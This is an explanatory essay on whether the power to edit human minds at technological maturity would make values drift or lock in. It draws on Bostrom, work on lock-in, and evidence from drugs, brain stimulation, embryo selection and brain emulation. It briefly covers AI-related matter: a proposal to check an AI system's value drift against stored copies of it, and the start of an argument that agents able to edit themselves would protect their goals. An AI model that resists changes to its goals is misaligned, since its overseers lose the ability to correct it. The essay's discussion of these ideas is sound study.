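# Human malleability at technological maturity, and whether it makes values drift or lock in

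## What Bostrom means by technological maturity and a malleable human nature

Human malleability is the degree to which people can deliberately change someone's body, abilities, feelings and values. Schooling, medicine, religious practice and drugs already change people, usually slowly and often with side effects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks that a civilization with nearly all feasible technology could go much further. *Deep Utopia* (Bostrom, 2024) describes a society where machines meet every practical need and human nature has become "fully malleable". Its members could choose their moods, their skills and what they care about.

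Writers who accept this premise disagree about what people would do with the power. Some expect people to make their present values permanent. A believer could remove the capacity for doubt, and a government could raise citizens who would never want another government. Others expect values to drift. People who can change their values easily may change them often, or people who have edited themselves to compete better may displace everyone else, until nothing we would now recognize as human remains. The same technology allows both outcomes, because if engineers can write a value into a mind, they can make it permanent or overwrite it later.

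### A ceiling without a date

Bostrom calls the condition in which this could happen technological maturity. The term comes from his work on existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. His 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* defines it as having capabilities that bring economic productivity and control over nature close to the maximum feasible.

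The definition describes a ceiling on capability, which a civilization might get near in a century, in a million years or never. The 2013 paper uses the term "permanent stagnation" for the case where humanity survives but never gets there. So a reader can accept everything Bostrom says about life at maturity and still doubt that anyone will live to see it. The definition also doesn't specify a route. In *The path to utopia*, a 2024 episode of the Clearer Thinking podcast, Bostrom said that a society could in principle get almost all the same capabilities without advanced AI, by writing separate software for each intellectual task. He thought AI was the realistic way, because one system that learns every task is a lot easier to build than a program for each.

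Calum Chace, a reviewer of *Deep Utopia*, finds it implausible that technological capability has a maximum, because every challenge people have solved so far has turned up several new ones, and he suspects that this will continue. But Bostrom's assumption is weaker than the one Chace rejects. Scientists could keep finding new questions long after engineers had got most of what they could out of matter and energy, and "close to the maximum" leaves room for later discoveries that add little. The harder problem is that a civilization below the maximum can't tell how far away it is, so it could wrongly believe itself mature.

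*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023), a study of whether advanced AI could keep institutions stable for millions of years, treats maturity as the point after which no major technology remains to invent. New technologies have often unsettled old values. The paper's examples include farming, which probably made people more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press, which helped Protestantism spread. At maturity that source of upheaval disappears, which matters for the argument about permanence. New inventions could still unsettle the values of a society that only thought it was mature.

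Bostrom defines technological maturity partly in terms of "control over nature". Brains are part of nature, so a civilization near the limit of that control would also be near the limit of control over brains. The definition leaves open how much control over brains is possible, which is a question for biology. It also leaves open what anyone would do with the capability, so a mature civilization could have the means to rewrite its members' values and forbid their use.

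### The steps to a plastic world

*Deep Utopia* is an odd source for a theory because Bostrom wrote it as a week of fictional lectures by an older version of himself, with handouts, fables and three friends who attend uninvited. Hammerton (2024), reviewing it for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, notes that it has no central thesis and that Bostrom hedges on several key questions. But the book does describe five utopias in a fairly orderly sequence, each removing a constraint that the previous one leaves in place.

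The lowest level is a utopia of governance and culture, in which people run the world better with the means they have. Most older utopias were of this kind. Scott Alexander explains in his *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia* that they still contained scarcity and sickness, but governments shared resources fairly and everyone had good health care. The next level is post-scarcity. Bostrom's example in the podcast interview is the Land of Cockayne, the medieval peasant's fantasy of endless food and rest. He points out that many people now have a full refrigerator but don't feel they live in utopia.

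In a post-work utopia, machines do all the paid labour. Bostrom calls the resulting loss of purpose "shallow redundancy" and considers it a fairly superficial problem. According to Bayesian Investor's 2024 review, one of his reasons is that children and retired people, who make up large parts of society, already do no paid work and are not considered failures. His remedy is a culture that teaches people to use leisure well.

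The post-instrumental utopia is stranger, because human effort serves no practical purpose there, even outside paid work. Bostrom calls this condition "deep redundancy", and most of the book is about it. In two examples Hammerton takes from the book, tiny robots could condition a person's body during sleep, which would make exercise unnecessary, and an AI could edit a person's brain to add knowledge and skills, which would make study pointless. Bostrom discusses the prospects for this kind of brain editing in a five-page handout with footnotes.

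The top rung is the plastic utopia, where people can reshape themselves as freely as their surroundings. In an interview with The Creative Process, Bostrom said he meant "plastic in the sense of malleable". His list of capabilities at technological maturity includes control of mood, motivation, personality and sensation. Daniel S. Smith, in a blog post on the book, adds the power to forget skills at will once they are no longer relevant. Bostrom calls a being with full knowledge of, and power over, its own internal states *autopotent*, a word he had already used in a 1997 post. The top two rungs overlap somewhat, since Hammerton's examples of wasted effort both involve altering a body or a brain. The plastic utopia differs in that people can also alter their motives.

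Bostrom compares practical necessity to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds its soft parts in shape. People have to earn the rent and brush their teeth, and he thinks these demands keep their characters in some kind of order. He asks what would happen once the demands were gone, and whether people would turn into "contented pleasure blobs". Losing these demands matters for the stability of values too. Today someone who erased all their own patience would probably soon be poor, ill or alone, which is a good reason to keep it. At technological maturity much of that penalty would disappear, at least for a person who faced no competitors. Values that had survived because they were useful would then need some other support.

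Self-editing still could not change everything. Chace retells an example that Bostrom borrows from Greg Egan's 1994 novel *Permutation City*, in which a character named Peer has rewired his brain to take great joy in carving chair legs. Peer carves hundreds of thousands of them without getting bored. Bostrom argues that Peer's life is boring anyway, because boringness is a property of the life, while boredom is only a feeling about it. If he is right, autopotent people could make themselves satisfied with any value, but it would still be an open question whether that value was a good one to have.

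### Limits that no technology removes

*New Book Summary*, a digest of *Deep Utopia* from the site ToSummarise, separates physical limits from limits that come from what people value. Energy and matter are physically finite, however good the engineering. Status is limited because of what people value. In the podcast interview, Bostrom gave the example of two billionaires who each want the biggest yacht in the world. If one has a 200-metre yacht and the other builds a 210-metre one, no amount of economic growth can satisfy both. Economists call such things positional goods because their worth depends on how they rank against what others have.

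Control over other people is limited in much the same way. Two people cannot each have the final say over the other, so outside a despotism everyone's control has limits. Bostrom concedes both limits. In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel replies that Bostrom underplays them, and that competition could keep the world from ever becoming plastic.

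In the yacht problem, malleability would let either billionaire edit away the wish to have the biggest yacht, and if both did so the conflict would be over. But whoever edits first lets the other have the biggest yacht, which counts as losing by the standards that person holds when deciding. It is therefore hard to want to remove a positional desire, though removing it is easy, and a billionaire might even choose to strengthen it.

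Some activities would lose their value if machines did them. Bostrom's example is a tradition whose point is that the living members of a community carry it on. If robots performed the rituals, the community would not be continuing the tradition. He thinks many of the purposes left in a solved world would also involve people needing one another to do particular things in person. These purposes depend on values that people could in principle edit out, so the rituals would last only if the community continued to value them.

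Bostrom asks which lives would be worth having at technological maturity, but doesn't predict whether human malleability would make values drift or lock in. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, reads the book as asking how creatures very like Bostrom might want to live for eons with total peace, vast wealth and obedient machines. *A Solved World*, a review in Arena Magazine, objects to that likeness. It argues that people who lived to see a plastic world would want to change, and that the world would mostly be home to beings that were no longer human. This is a prediction about values, and assessing it requires knowing what would count as a change in them.

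### Which changes count as drift

Philosophers call the things people want for their own sake final values, and the things they want only as a means to something else instrumental values. Money is the standard example of an instrumental value. In a 2012 paper on the goals of intelligent machines, Bostrom used this distinction to argue that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate ones.

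At technological maturity, many instrumental values would lapse. Someone who stops caring about dental hygiene because their teeth no longer need care has kept the same final values. The same may be true of someone who gives up running, depending on why they ran. If they ran for their health, a machine that keeps them fit removes their reason to run, but if they loved running itself, giving it up is a real change in their final values. Most runners have probably never had to find out which is true of them. Hammerton reports that Bostrom compares his whole thought experiment, in which extreme conditions reveal what human values are made of, to a particle accelerator.

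Desires also come in levels. A smoker can have a first-order desire for a cigarette and a higher-order desire to be rid of that craving. A higher-order desire is a desire about which desires to have. Today smokers often give in to the craving. With precise control over motivation, a smoker could remove it in a moment, so higher-order desires would have far more influence over what people became. But higher-order desires could be edited too, and the smoker could just as easily delete the desire to be rid of the craving.

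Value drift is change in final values that the earlier holders would not endorse on reflection. Someone who cares about animal suffering and stops eating octopuses after learning that they feel pain has not drifted, because their final value is the same. Someone who thinks for years about what they owe to strangers and comes to care about them for their own sake does have a new final value, but this is revision rather than drift if their earlier self would have accepted the reasoning. Bostrom expects some shifts that the earlier holders would probably endorse. He describes "quiet values", such as honouring one's ancestors or giving one's life a beautiful shape, which go unnoticed while people are occupied with hunger and injustice. He thinks it would be appropriate to give these values more weight if those problems were solved.

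The test has to ask the earlier holder, because whoever changed the value could also have made the later self approve of the change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe something close to this for AI systems. An institution could store a copy of a system with its original values, restart that copy years later, tell it only what it needs to know to judge the present case, and see whether it agrees with its successor. They suggest using several copies and informing each one differently, so that the order in which a copy learned things would matter less. If the less informed copies strongly disagreed with the successor, that would be a warning sign.

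The old copy's disagreement would only be a warning. It could mean that the successor's values had drifted, or that the successor had understood something that takes longer to explain. The definition of drift has the same weakness because it depends on what counts as reflection, and people who disagree about that will disagree about which changes are drift.

### Lock-in and path-dependence

The opposite outcome is lock-in. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that a feature of the long-term future becomes locked in at a particular time if there was notable uncertainty beforehand about how it would turn out, and much less afterwards. In global value lock-in, powerful actors might end up adopting any of many different values before the event. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any powerful actor in that civilization will ever adopt one from outside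 it. They also use the term for a lock-in that eventually ends, as long as it lasts for at least millions of years and makes a substantial difference to how good the future is.

"Unlikely" here means unlikely in the eyes of an imaginary observer, not by anyone's present guess. This observer has watched millions of civilizations like ours and knows how they tended to go, but still treats such things as the weather and the exact DNA of future people as chance. Lock-in happens when the range of outcomes this observer considers likely narrows. People living through the event might not notice it.

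The philosopher Toby Ord had defined the term differently. In *The Precipice* (2020) he wrote of a time when key aspects of a civilization's future become "almost impossible to change". That wording concerns ability, which is hard to define when minds are malleable. For example, the members of a society might all edit themselves to abhor any change to their constitution. They would still have the votes and the legal power to amend it, but they never would. Whether change is "almost impossible" for them depends on whether something counts as an option if nobody could bring themselves to do it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman avoid this question by asking only what is likely to happen, so the society is locked in on their definition.

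They admit that their definition does not distinguish a society that rashly fixed its first guess about how to live from one that has thought for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind, though it remains willing to. The definition treats them alike because both have a narrow range of likely outcomes, but most people would fear the rash society and might admire the thoughtful one.

The definition also has two less obvious consequences. First, locked-in values can still change, because a society could keep changing its mind forever within a narrow range. It could also drift first and lock in later, permanently fixing values that its founders would have hated. Second, lock-in requires a future that was open to begin with. The authors mention the possibility that Darwinian pressure will push intelligent life towards maximal reproduction whatever anyone does now. Values would then end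 up in a narrow range without any event having locked them in, because the range of outcomes the observer considered likely was narrow from the start.

The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), calls this the best definition of lock-in he knows but still prefers a different term. "Lock-in" suggests a state that nobody can leave, but he worries most about cases in which powerful people could change course and don't. Defining lock-in as a state that persists does not help much. A society might be stuck in an endless cycle of boom and bust, in which no single state persists. Or one country might come to dominate the world and then change its form of government many times, yet which country it was could still matter enormously to the far future. MacAskill adds that no sharp line divides "notable" uncertainty from the ordinary kind, so lock-in differs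 only in degree from weaker kinds of influence.

He therefore uses the term "persistent path-dependence" for an effect that meets three conditions: it could easily have failed to occur if history had gone differently, it can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilization's lifetime, and it changes how good one should expect the future to be. On this view, lock-in is a large amount of predictable path-dependence, so one can ask how much of it an event produces without deciding whether the event has ruled out all other outcomes.

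### One pill

Suppose a woman named Marta promised her dying father to keep the family orchard. She values honouring the wishes of the dead for its own sake. A doctor offers her a safe pill that sets the strength of this one value to any level she picks from 0 to 100. She is now at 100, and she can come back for another pill every month.

Marta may judge the pill by what she cares about today. At zero she would sell the orchard, which she now thinks would be a betrayal, so she leaves the level at 100. Then she worries that she might change it in a weak moment, and asks the doctor for a setting that also makes her want to keep the value as it is. MacAskill calls such preferences self-protective. His example is a person who chooses to want to obey a religious teacher and to want to keep that desire. With this setting, Marta will refuse every later pill because she wants no change.

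Or she may start with a small adjustment. The orchard keeps her awake at night, and she would like to care a little less, so she picks 90. When she returns a month later, she finds the promise a little less binding and sees no harm in 80. If she always accepts a setting within ten points of her current one, ten pills will take her to zero, although at the start she would have refused anything below 90. She approved of every step when she took it, but the result still counts as drift because the original Marta would not endorse where she ended up. If she had foreseen the whole sequence, she might have refused the first pill.

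The two stories can also combine. Suppose that each month, before she takes her pill, Marta has a 5 per cent chance of deciding to fix her setting for good. The chance that she has still not done so after 50 months is 0.95 to the power of 50, or about 8 per cent, and it keeps shrinking. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman apply the same reasoning to whole societies: if there is some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, a society should eventually end up in one. The reasoning works only if the chance does not dwindle and no relative, court or rival can reset her later. In that case, her final setting depends on when she fixes it. If she does so in the second month, she stays at 90 and keeps the orchard, but if she waits a year, she stays at zero.

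## Evidence from biology and neuroscience on how far people can be changed

Marta's pill changes one value by a chosen amount and leaves the rest of her alone. No existing treatment does that. Several change what people want, sometimes a lot, but some alter a desire nobody meant to touch, others weaken the right desire by an amount no doctor can predict for a given patient, and most change something else as well. So there is much better evidence that desires can be changed than that anyone can change them predictably, and hardly any evidence that they can be changed without side effects. Therapy, practice and persuasion (including by AI) also change people, but drugs, electrodes, genes and software act on the brain more directly.

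### Drugs

Parkinson's disease kills brain cells that make dopamine, a chemical messenger that is involved in movement and in how strongly rewards attract people. Drugs that imitate dopamine, called dopamine agonists, ease stiffness and slowness, but some patients who take them start to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively.

The best-known study of this effect is DOMINION, in which Daniel Weintraub and colleagues examined 3,090 patients. According to NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*, they picked patients at random from scheduled clinic visits in the United States and Canada and interviewed them about four compulsions. A drug manufacturer supported the work. MDedge reported from a medical congress that 17 per cent of patients on an agonist had at least one current compulsion, compared with 7 per cent of those not on one. Those percentages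 give an odds ratio of 2.72.

| Compulsion | On a dopamine agonist | Not on one |
|---|---|---|
| Buying | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Sexual behaviour | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Gambling | 3.5% | 1.6% |

DOMINION looked at each patient only once, so it can't show by itself that the drugs caused the compulsions. For example, doctors may give agonists more often to younger patients, who are more prone to compulsions anyway. But other evidence points to the drugs. In a Spanish cohort of 613 patients, *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson’s disease with impulse control disorders* found that the risk rose with the dose. The review *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson's Disease* lists an American study of 1,884 patients in which pathological gambling appeared as doctors increased agonist treatment and resolved when they reduced it. *Progress of non‐motor symptoms in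 early‐onset Parkinson's disease* reports that lowering the dose usually helps with the other compulsions too.

So a drug can create a strong desire in an adult who never asked for it, but it cannot reliably create a particular desire. More than four in five of the DOMINION patients on agonists had no compulsion, and those who did differed in what they craved. In a European survey, *The Parkinson’s Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, 23.2 per cent of people with Parkinson's reported binge eating, 14.7 per cent an excessive hobby and 4.2 per cent pathological gambling. The Spanish patients with compulsions were more likely to have had such problems before, or to have an impulsive personality. The drug probably makes rewards in general more attractive, and the patient's history and surroundings then strongly influence which reward takes over.

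Semaglutide, which doctors prescribe for obesity as Wegovy, weakens the desire to eat by imitating GLP-1, a hormone that also acts on brain areas involved in reward. Some patients who took drugs of this type to lose weight found they had also lost interest in drinking. In *Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder*, Klausen, Justesen and colleagues (2026) gave weekly injections of semaglutide or salt water to 108 people in Copenhagen who had obesity and wanted help with their drinking. Everyone was also offered talking therapy. Participants wore blindfolds and listened to music during the injections, in case the click of the semaglutide pen revealed which one they were getting.

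Over 26 weeks, the share of days on which people drank heavily fell by 41.1 percentage points with semaglutide and 26.4 with placebo. (NIH's *Adding weekly GLP-1 to cognitive behavioral therapy further reduces heavy drinking* (2026) calls the first figure a 41.1 per cent reduction, which understates the drop.) Both groups started at about 17 heavy drinking days out of 30 and ended at roughly five with semaglutide and nine with placebo, so much of the improvement happened without the drug. Craving, on a scale from 0 to 30, fell by 9.2 points with semaglutide and 6.1 with placebo.

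The drug had many other effects. People on semaglutide lost 11 kilograms on average, against 2 on placebo. Nausea affected 57 per cent of them, against 7 per cent on placebo, and 24 per cent developed an aversion to food, against 2 per cent. Perhaps they still wanted a drink but felt too full or too sick to have one. Klausen and colleagues think nausea is an unlikely explanation because it usually passed. Singh and Das (2026), in *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking*, say that indirect explanations, such as weight loss and earlier fullness, deserve equal consideration. They also point to a trial in which a related drug, exenatide, reduced the response of reward areas to alcohol cues even though it did not reduce drinking in the group as a whole.

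The participants in Copenhagen had come for help, so the drug served their higher-order desires by weakening a craving they already wanted to lose. Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues (2025), in *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, recruited 48 people who were not trying to cut down. These people had volunteered for a drug trial, but they had declared no wish to want alcohol less. Nine weeks of low doses still reduced their craving and the amount they drank on drinking days, though not the number of drinking days. Singh and Das note that nobody has shown that the effect lasts once people stop the injections, so semaglutide may only suppress the desire while people take it.

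Trials of psychedelics provide more direct evidence about values because some included questionnaires on personality and belief. These drugs act mainly on a receptor for serotonin, another chemical messenger, and alter perception and thought for several hours, often with a feeling of great insight. MacLean, Johnson and Griffiths (2011) tested the personality of 52 healthy volunteers before and after a high dose of psilocybin, the active compound in magic mushrooms. Openness, a trait that covers imagination, feeling for beauty and interest in new ideas, rose in the volunteers who had what the researchers classed as a mystical experience, and it was still higher more than a year later. The other volunteers showed no comparable change.

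Timmermann and colleagues (2021) surveyed people before and after psychedelic ceremonies and found that they moved away from the view that everything is physical. Some of the shift remained six months later, but people who sign up for a ceremony may be hoping for such a change. Weiss and colleagues (2024) compared psilocybin therapy with escitalopram, an ordinary antidepressant, in 59 depressed patients and found that personality changed in broadly similar ways in both groups. Some of the apparent effect of psychedelics on personality may therefore come from people becoming less depressed. Therapists also can't choose what insight a patient has, even though they can choose the dose and the music.

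### Electrodes and ultrasound

Deep brain stimulation acts on a smaller area of the brain than a drug does. A surgeon places electrodes at a chosen spot and connects them to a device like a heart pacemaker. A clinician then sets the strength, length and frequency of the electrical pulses. The clinician can also turn the device off, so researchers can test whether a new preference depends on the current.

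*A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes Mr. B., who had suffered from obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years. Surgeons placed electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a small brain region involved in reward. With stimulation and therapy, his score on a standard symptom scale fell within six months from 33 (extremely severe) to 8 (mild). He began to call himself "Mr. B. II". He had never cared much about music and had preferred the Rolling Stones for decades. About half a year after the operation, he heard "Ring of Fire" on the radio, was deeply moved, and from then on listened to almost nothing but Johnny Cash. When the stimulator's battery ran down, he went back to his old favourites.

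Nobody had planned this or could have predicted it from the position of the electrodes. His old taste returned whenever the current stopped, which is good evidence that the stimulation was involved. Mantione and colleagues suggest that Johnny Cash's music may have suited the self-image that came with the patient's new confidence. If so, the stimulation changed his taste indirectly, by changing his mood.

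Reports of individual patients like Mr. B. led ethicists to worry that deep brain stimulation often changes who people are. In 2018 Frédéric Gilbert and colleagues argued that this worry had grown despite little evidence. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues replied in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality* that the worry was exaggerated but not baseless.

Most of the data on deep brain stimulation come from people with Parkinson's, who receive it to treat movement problems. In *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021) found very little evidence that broad personality traits change. But they found only one randomised trial that had measured personality, and most of the other studies were too small to detect any but strong effects.

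Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2024), in *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation*, asked patients before surgery to name the three personal characteristics they most feared losing. The patients, and someone close to them, rated these characteristics before the operation and again six and twelve months after it. Of the 49 patients who completed the study, 23 showed clearly more of at least one valued characteristic at six months and 4 showed clearly less. Ratings by the people close to them were similar. These results are reassuring about the changes patients feared, but the method would have missed any change they hadn't thought of, such as a change in musical taste.

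*Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy* (Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues, 2025) reported much more negative answers. Of 17 patients with stimulators, 12 said they had become less extraverted, and 14 of their 17 relatives thought the patients had become more neurotic. Eight patients thought they had become more agreeable, while several relatives thought the opposite. But they were all looking back over a median of four years, during which the disease had continued. Doctors also usually reduce dopamine drugs after the operation, which could itself make someone less outgoing. The questionnaire asked only whether each characteristic had increased, decreased or stayed the same, and a trait counted as changed unless the answers cancelled out exactly, so a single answer could be enough.

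The prospective study deserves more weight, though it had no comparison group and shares several authors with the 2021 review. Large, unwelcome personality changes after stimulation seem to be uncommon, and smaller ones are hard to rule out. *Complications and Ethical Challenges in Neurosurgery for Psychiatric Disorders* also describes personality changes as uncommon and usually mild and temporary. *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* argues that in psychiatric patients such a change may be part of getting better rather than a side effect, because the treatment targets circuits for thought, emotion and reward.

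Stimulation can have unintended effects even when the surgeon hits the target. Wilt and colleagues explain that the circuit for movement runs parallel to those for planning, emotion and self-restraint, so current meant for one can spread into the next. Clinicians can usually correct the resulting symptoms quickly by adjusting the settings, which they could not do if they had cut the tissue.

Focused ultrasound can now reach some of the same brain regions without surgery, by aiming sound waves through the skull. *Translational prospectives for deep brain stimulation and low-intensity focused ultrasound neuromodulation* describes a study of people with severe opioid addiction in which treating the nucleus accumbens reduced craving in response to drug cues by about 90 per cent. Urine tests showed that seven of the eight patients were abstinent after 30 days and five after 90. Everyone knew they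 were getting the real treatment, and trials against a sham version were still pending.

An earlier pilot with four patients shows how broad the effect can be. *Focused ultrasound neuromodulation for psychiatric disorders* reports that one participant's craving for opioids fell from 3.6 to 1.9 and craving for methamphetamine from 3.2 to zero. That breadth is welcome for someone addicted to both drugs. But stimulating the same region also gave Mr. B. his new taste in music, and it is hard to change just one want in a region that serves so many.

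### Genes

Genes influence how a brain develops. Researchers estimate how much they matter by comparing identical twins, who share virtually all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of those that vary between people. The simplest method doubles the difference between the two groups' correlations. If identical twins correlate at 0.5 on some trait and fraternal twins at 0.3, its heritability is 2 × (0.5 − 0.3), or 40 per cent. Vukasović and Bratko (2015) found about the same figure for personality when they combined twin, family and adoption studies.

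Values and attitudes are partly heritable too. Hatemi and colleagues (2014) pooled more than 12,000 twin pairs from five democracies and found genetic influence on nearly every measure of political ideology. Koenig and colleagues (2005) asked adult male twins how religious they were and how religious they had been while growing up. Genes accounted for about 12 per cent of the differences in adolescence and 44 per cent in adulthood, after the twins had left their parents' homes.

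Heritability measures how much of the existing variation in a trait across a population goes with genetic differences, not how far the trait can change. If everyone took a drug that halved their aggression, aggression could be just as heritable as before. Traits like aggression or honouring the dead depend on thousands of genetic variants, each with a tiny effect, rather than on a single gene, and many of those variants also influence other traits.

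Parents who use IVF can already choose among embryos. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated how much this could raise IQ, which has a standard deviation of 15 points. They assume that the predicted IQs of embryos from the same parents have a standard deviation of 7.5 points, which follows if genes account for half the variance in IQ and half of that genetic variance lies within families. The highest of ten random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of ten embryos would gain about 11.5 points (1.54 × 7.5) over the average embryo.

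That figure requires a perfect predictor of the genetic differences. With an imperfect one, the gain shrinks in proportion to the correlation between the predicted and true differences, so a correlation of 0.3 reduces the 11.5 points to about 3.5. Karavani and colleagues (2019), using the predictors of the time, estimated a gain of around 2.5 points. Adding more embryos has diminishing returns. Even with perfect prediction, selecting the best of a hundred would gain only 18.8 points.

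The same arithmetic applies to a personality trait such as trust in other people. Suppose its heritability is 40 per cent and half of the genetic variance lies within families. Siblings' genetic scores then have a standard deviation of √0.2, or about 0.45, times the trait's standard deviation in the population. With a perfect predictor, picking the best of ten would raise an average child to around the 75th percentile. With a correlation of 0.2, which may be generous for personality, the child would reach about the 56th, a difference parents might never notice.

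Shulman and Bostrom also considered repeating selection over many generations in the laboratory by turning cells from the chosen embryos into new eggs and sperm. With ten embryos per round and ten rounds, they put the upper limit on the gain at about 130 IQ points. This would require reliable artificial eggs and sperm. In 2025 a team in Oregon made 82 egg cells using the nuclei of human skin cells and fertilised them, but only about 9 per cent developed to the stage at which doctors normally transfer an embryo, and these had abnormal chromosomes.

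Companies already sell ordinary embryo selection. In June 2025 the American company Nucleus Genomics launched a $5,999 service that compares up to 20 embryos on disease risks and on traits including predicted IQ. Gene editing has advanced furthest in patients already born. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby known as KJ, who had a rare metabolic disease, with a gene editor made to correct his particular mutation. It worked on cells in his liver, which is much easier to reach than the brain, and it repaired one faulty gene rather than altering thousands of genetic variants with small effects. Editing embryos is far more contentious. He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018 and went to prison in China. In 2025 several gene-therapy organisations called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing, while the start-up Preventive raised about $30 million to study whether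 it could be done safely.

Unlike the other routes, embryo selection determines which child is born rather than changing an existing person. That child can still grow up to reject whatever the parents were selecting for. Selection could shift the average temperament of a population over several generations, but it doesn't give adults any more control over their own values.

### Software copies of brains

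A whole-brain emulation would be a working software copy of a particular brain. To make one, researchers would have to scan the brain in enough detail, infer from the scan how each cell and connection behaves, and run the result on a computer.

By the end of 2025, the largest complete maps of a brain's wiring were of fruit flies. The FlyWire project published the wiring of an adult female's brain in 2024, with 139,255 neurons and around 50 million connections. A map of a male fly's whole central nervous system followed in 2025 and has about 166,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many as the female fly's. Only fragments of mammal brains have been mapped. In 2025 the MICrONS project released a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex with more than 500 million connections. It had also recorded many of the neurons' activity while the mouse was alive,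 which matters because a wiring diagram alone doesn't show how strongly the cells affect each other or how they respond to hormones.

Simulations have been much larger. In 2025, researchers from Japan and the Allen Institute in Seattle ran a model of a mouse's entire cortex, with nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion connections. A team at Fudan University in Shanghai had already simulated 86 billion simple neurons, as many as in a human brain. But the Fudan model used simplified cells and estimated connections, so it didn't reproduce any particular person's brain. An emulation also needs the right connections, and the projects that have come closest to getting them right have mapped flies.

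If emulation did work, it would make people more malleable than any of the other routes. An engineer could change a single connection, whereas an electrical current spreads and a drug also reaches the stomach. The engineer could save the original, edit a copy, watch how it behaved and delete the edit if it went wrong. A mind in software could also take up new values in seconds, while an embryo takes decades to grow up. But a team could have every connection in Marta's brain on a disk and still not know which ones to alter to make her care less about the orchard.

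### From physically possible to fully malleable

Some writers think that enough technology would leave nothing in human nature fixed. In *Technology will destroy human nature*, Kaj Sotala argues that humans occupy a narrow region in a much larger space of possible minds, kept there by constraints that technology could remove. People might reprogram their desires, join their brains into one mind, copy the best workers, or hand over more and more of their thinking to outside programs until no conscious experience was left. Sotala also counts our present inability to build superintelligent AI among the constraints, and raises a milder worry about people who always know the best way to get what they want and have the willpower to follow it.

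*Technology will destroy human nature* predicts that human traits would be lost once they stopped being useful. Sotala's model for this is a 1967 experiment in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman gave the RNA of a virus everything it needed to copy itself and repeatedly moved the copies to a fresh supply. The strands no longer had to make a protein coat or infect anything, and those that copied themselves fastest took over. After 74 generations, the RNA had shrunk from 4,500 units of genetic code to 220.

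That forecast depends on competition as well as technology, and the technology has advanced very unevenly. Drugs and electrodes have made desires slightly easier to change. As for joined minds, a 2019 experiment called BrainNet let two people send a third a yes-or-no signal about whether to rotate a block in a video game, which is far from a shared stream of consciousness. Copying workers would require brain emulation. These limits are reasons to doubt that a plastic world is close, but not that it is possible.

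The entanglement objection would apply even at technological maturity. Values seem to depend on memory, emotion and ability, so perhaps nobody can edit one value alone. Daniel Dennett made a similar point about beliefs in *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* (2013). He imagined a surgeon who inserts into a man's brain the belief that he has an older brother in Cleveland. When someone asks his brother's name, he has no idea. Unless the surgeon has also added a name, childhood memories and much else, the man will either drop the belief or seem deranged.

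Marta's value has the same sort of support. She wants to keep the orchard because she remembers her father, loved him, and thinks promises bind people. If the pill removes only this value, she will still remember her promise and think that promises bind, so she may reason her way back to wanting to keep the orchard. To prevent that, the doctor could weaken her grief or her respect for promises in general, but then she might start breaking promises to living people too.

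Some of this entanglement is an accident of how brains are built. Circuits for different jobs happen to lie next to each other, and one chemical messenger serves many purposes. Better tools should be able to separate things that are connected only in this way. Redondo and colleagues (2014) give an example in male mice. They labelled the neurons that were active during an electric shock, and later reactivated them while the mice were with females. Reactivating these neurons drove the mice away before this pairing, but attracted them afterwards. The researchers had reversed the emotional effect of a memory trace without replacing the trace. This worked with cells in the hippocampus, which is important for memory, but not with cells in the amygdala, which is more closely tied to emotion.

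Other links are part of the value itself. Someone can't treasure a particular friendship without remembering the friend, or love the finer points of chess without being able to follow a game. More precise tools won't help here, because an edit that removes the memory or the ability also removes the value. An edit could still change everything together, giving Marta a different past and different loves along with her new indifference to the orchard. The objection therefore shows that many values can change only in groups, not that they are beyond the reach of technology. "Fully malleable" is too strong if it means that people could set each value independently.

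This matters for drift because editing one value may unintentionally change others. It also makes lock-in harder to limit. If Marta wants to be sure she will still honour her father's wish in a thousand years, locking in that one value may not be enough. She may also have to protect the memories and feelings that support it, and the more of herself she protects, the less she can learn or change in other ways.

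Emulation would let her find out in advance. Engineers could make the edit in a copy, run it for several simulated years, and see what else had changed before they edited the original. But side effects depend on what happens to a person. Mr. B. might never have become a Johnny Cash fan if he hadn't been listening to the radio that day, so a simulation in which a different song came on might not have shown this side effect.

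## The theoretical argument that people who can edit their values would fix them

People who edit their own values have to choose the edits using the values they already have. Someone who wants to keep her orchard, for example, has a reason to refuse any pill that would make her want to sell it. This is the main theoretical reason to expect lock-in. Philosophers and computer scientists developed the argument mostly for artificial agents, which can have a single clear goal and full access to their own code. People have many goals, often vague ones, and it isn't obvious how much of the argument applies to them.

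### A pleasure-seeker that can reach the switch

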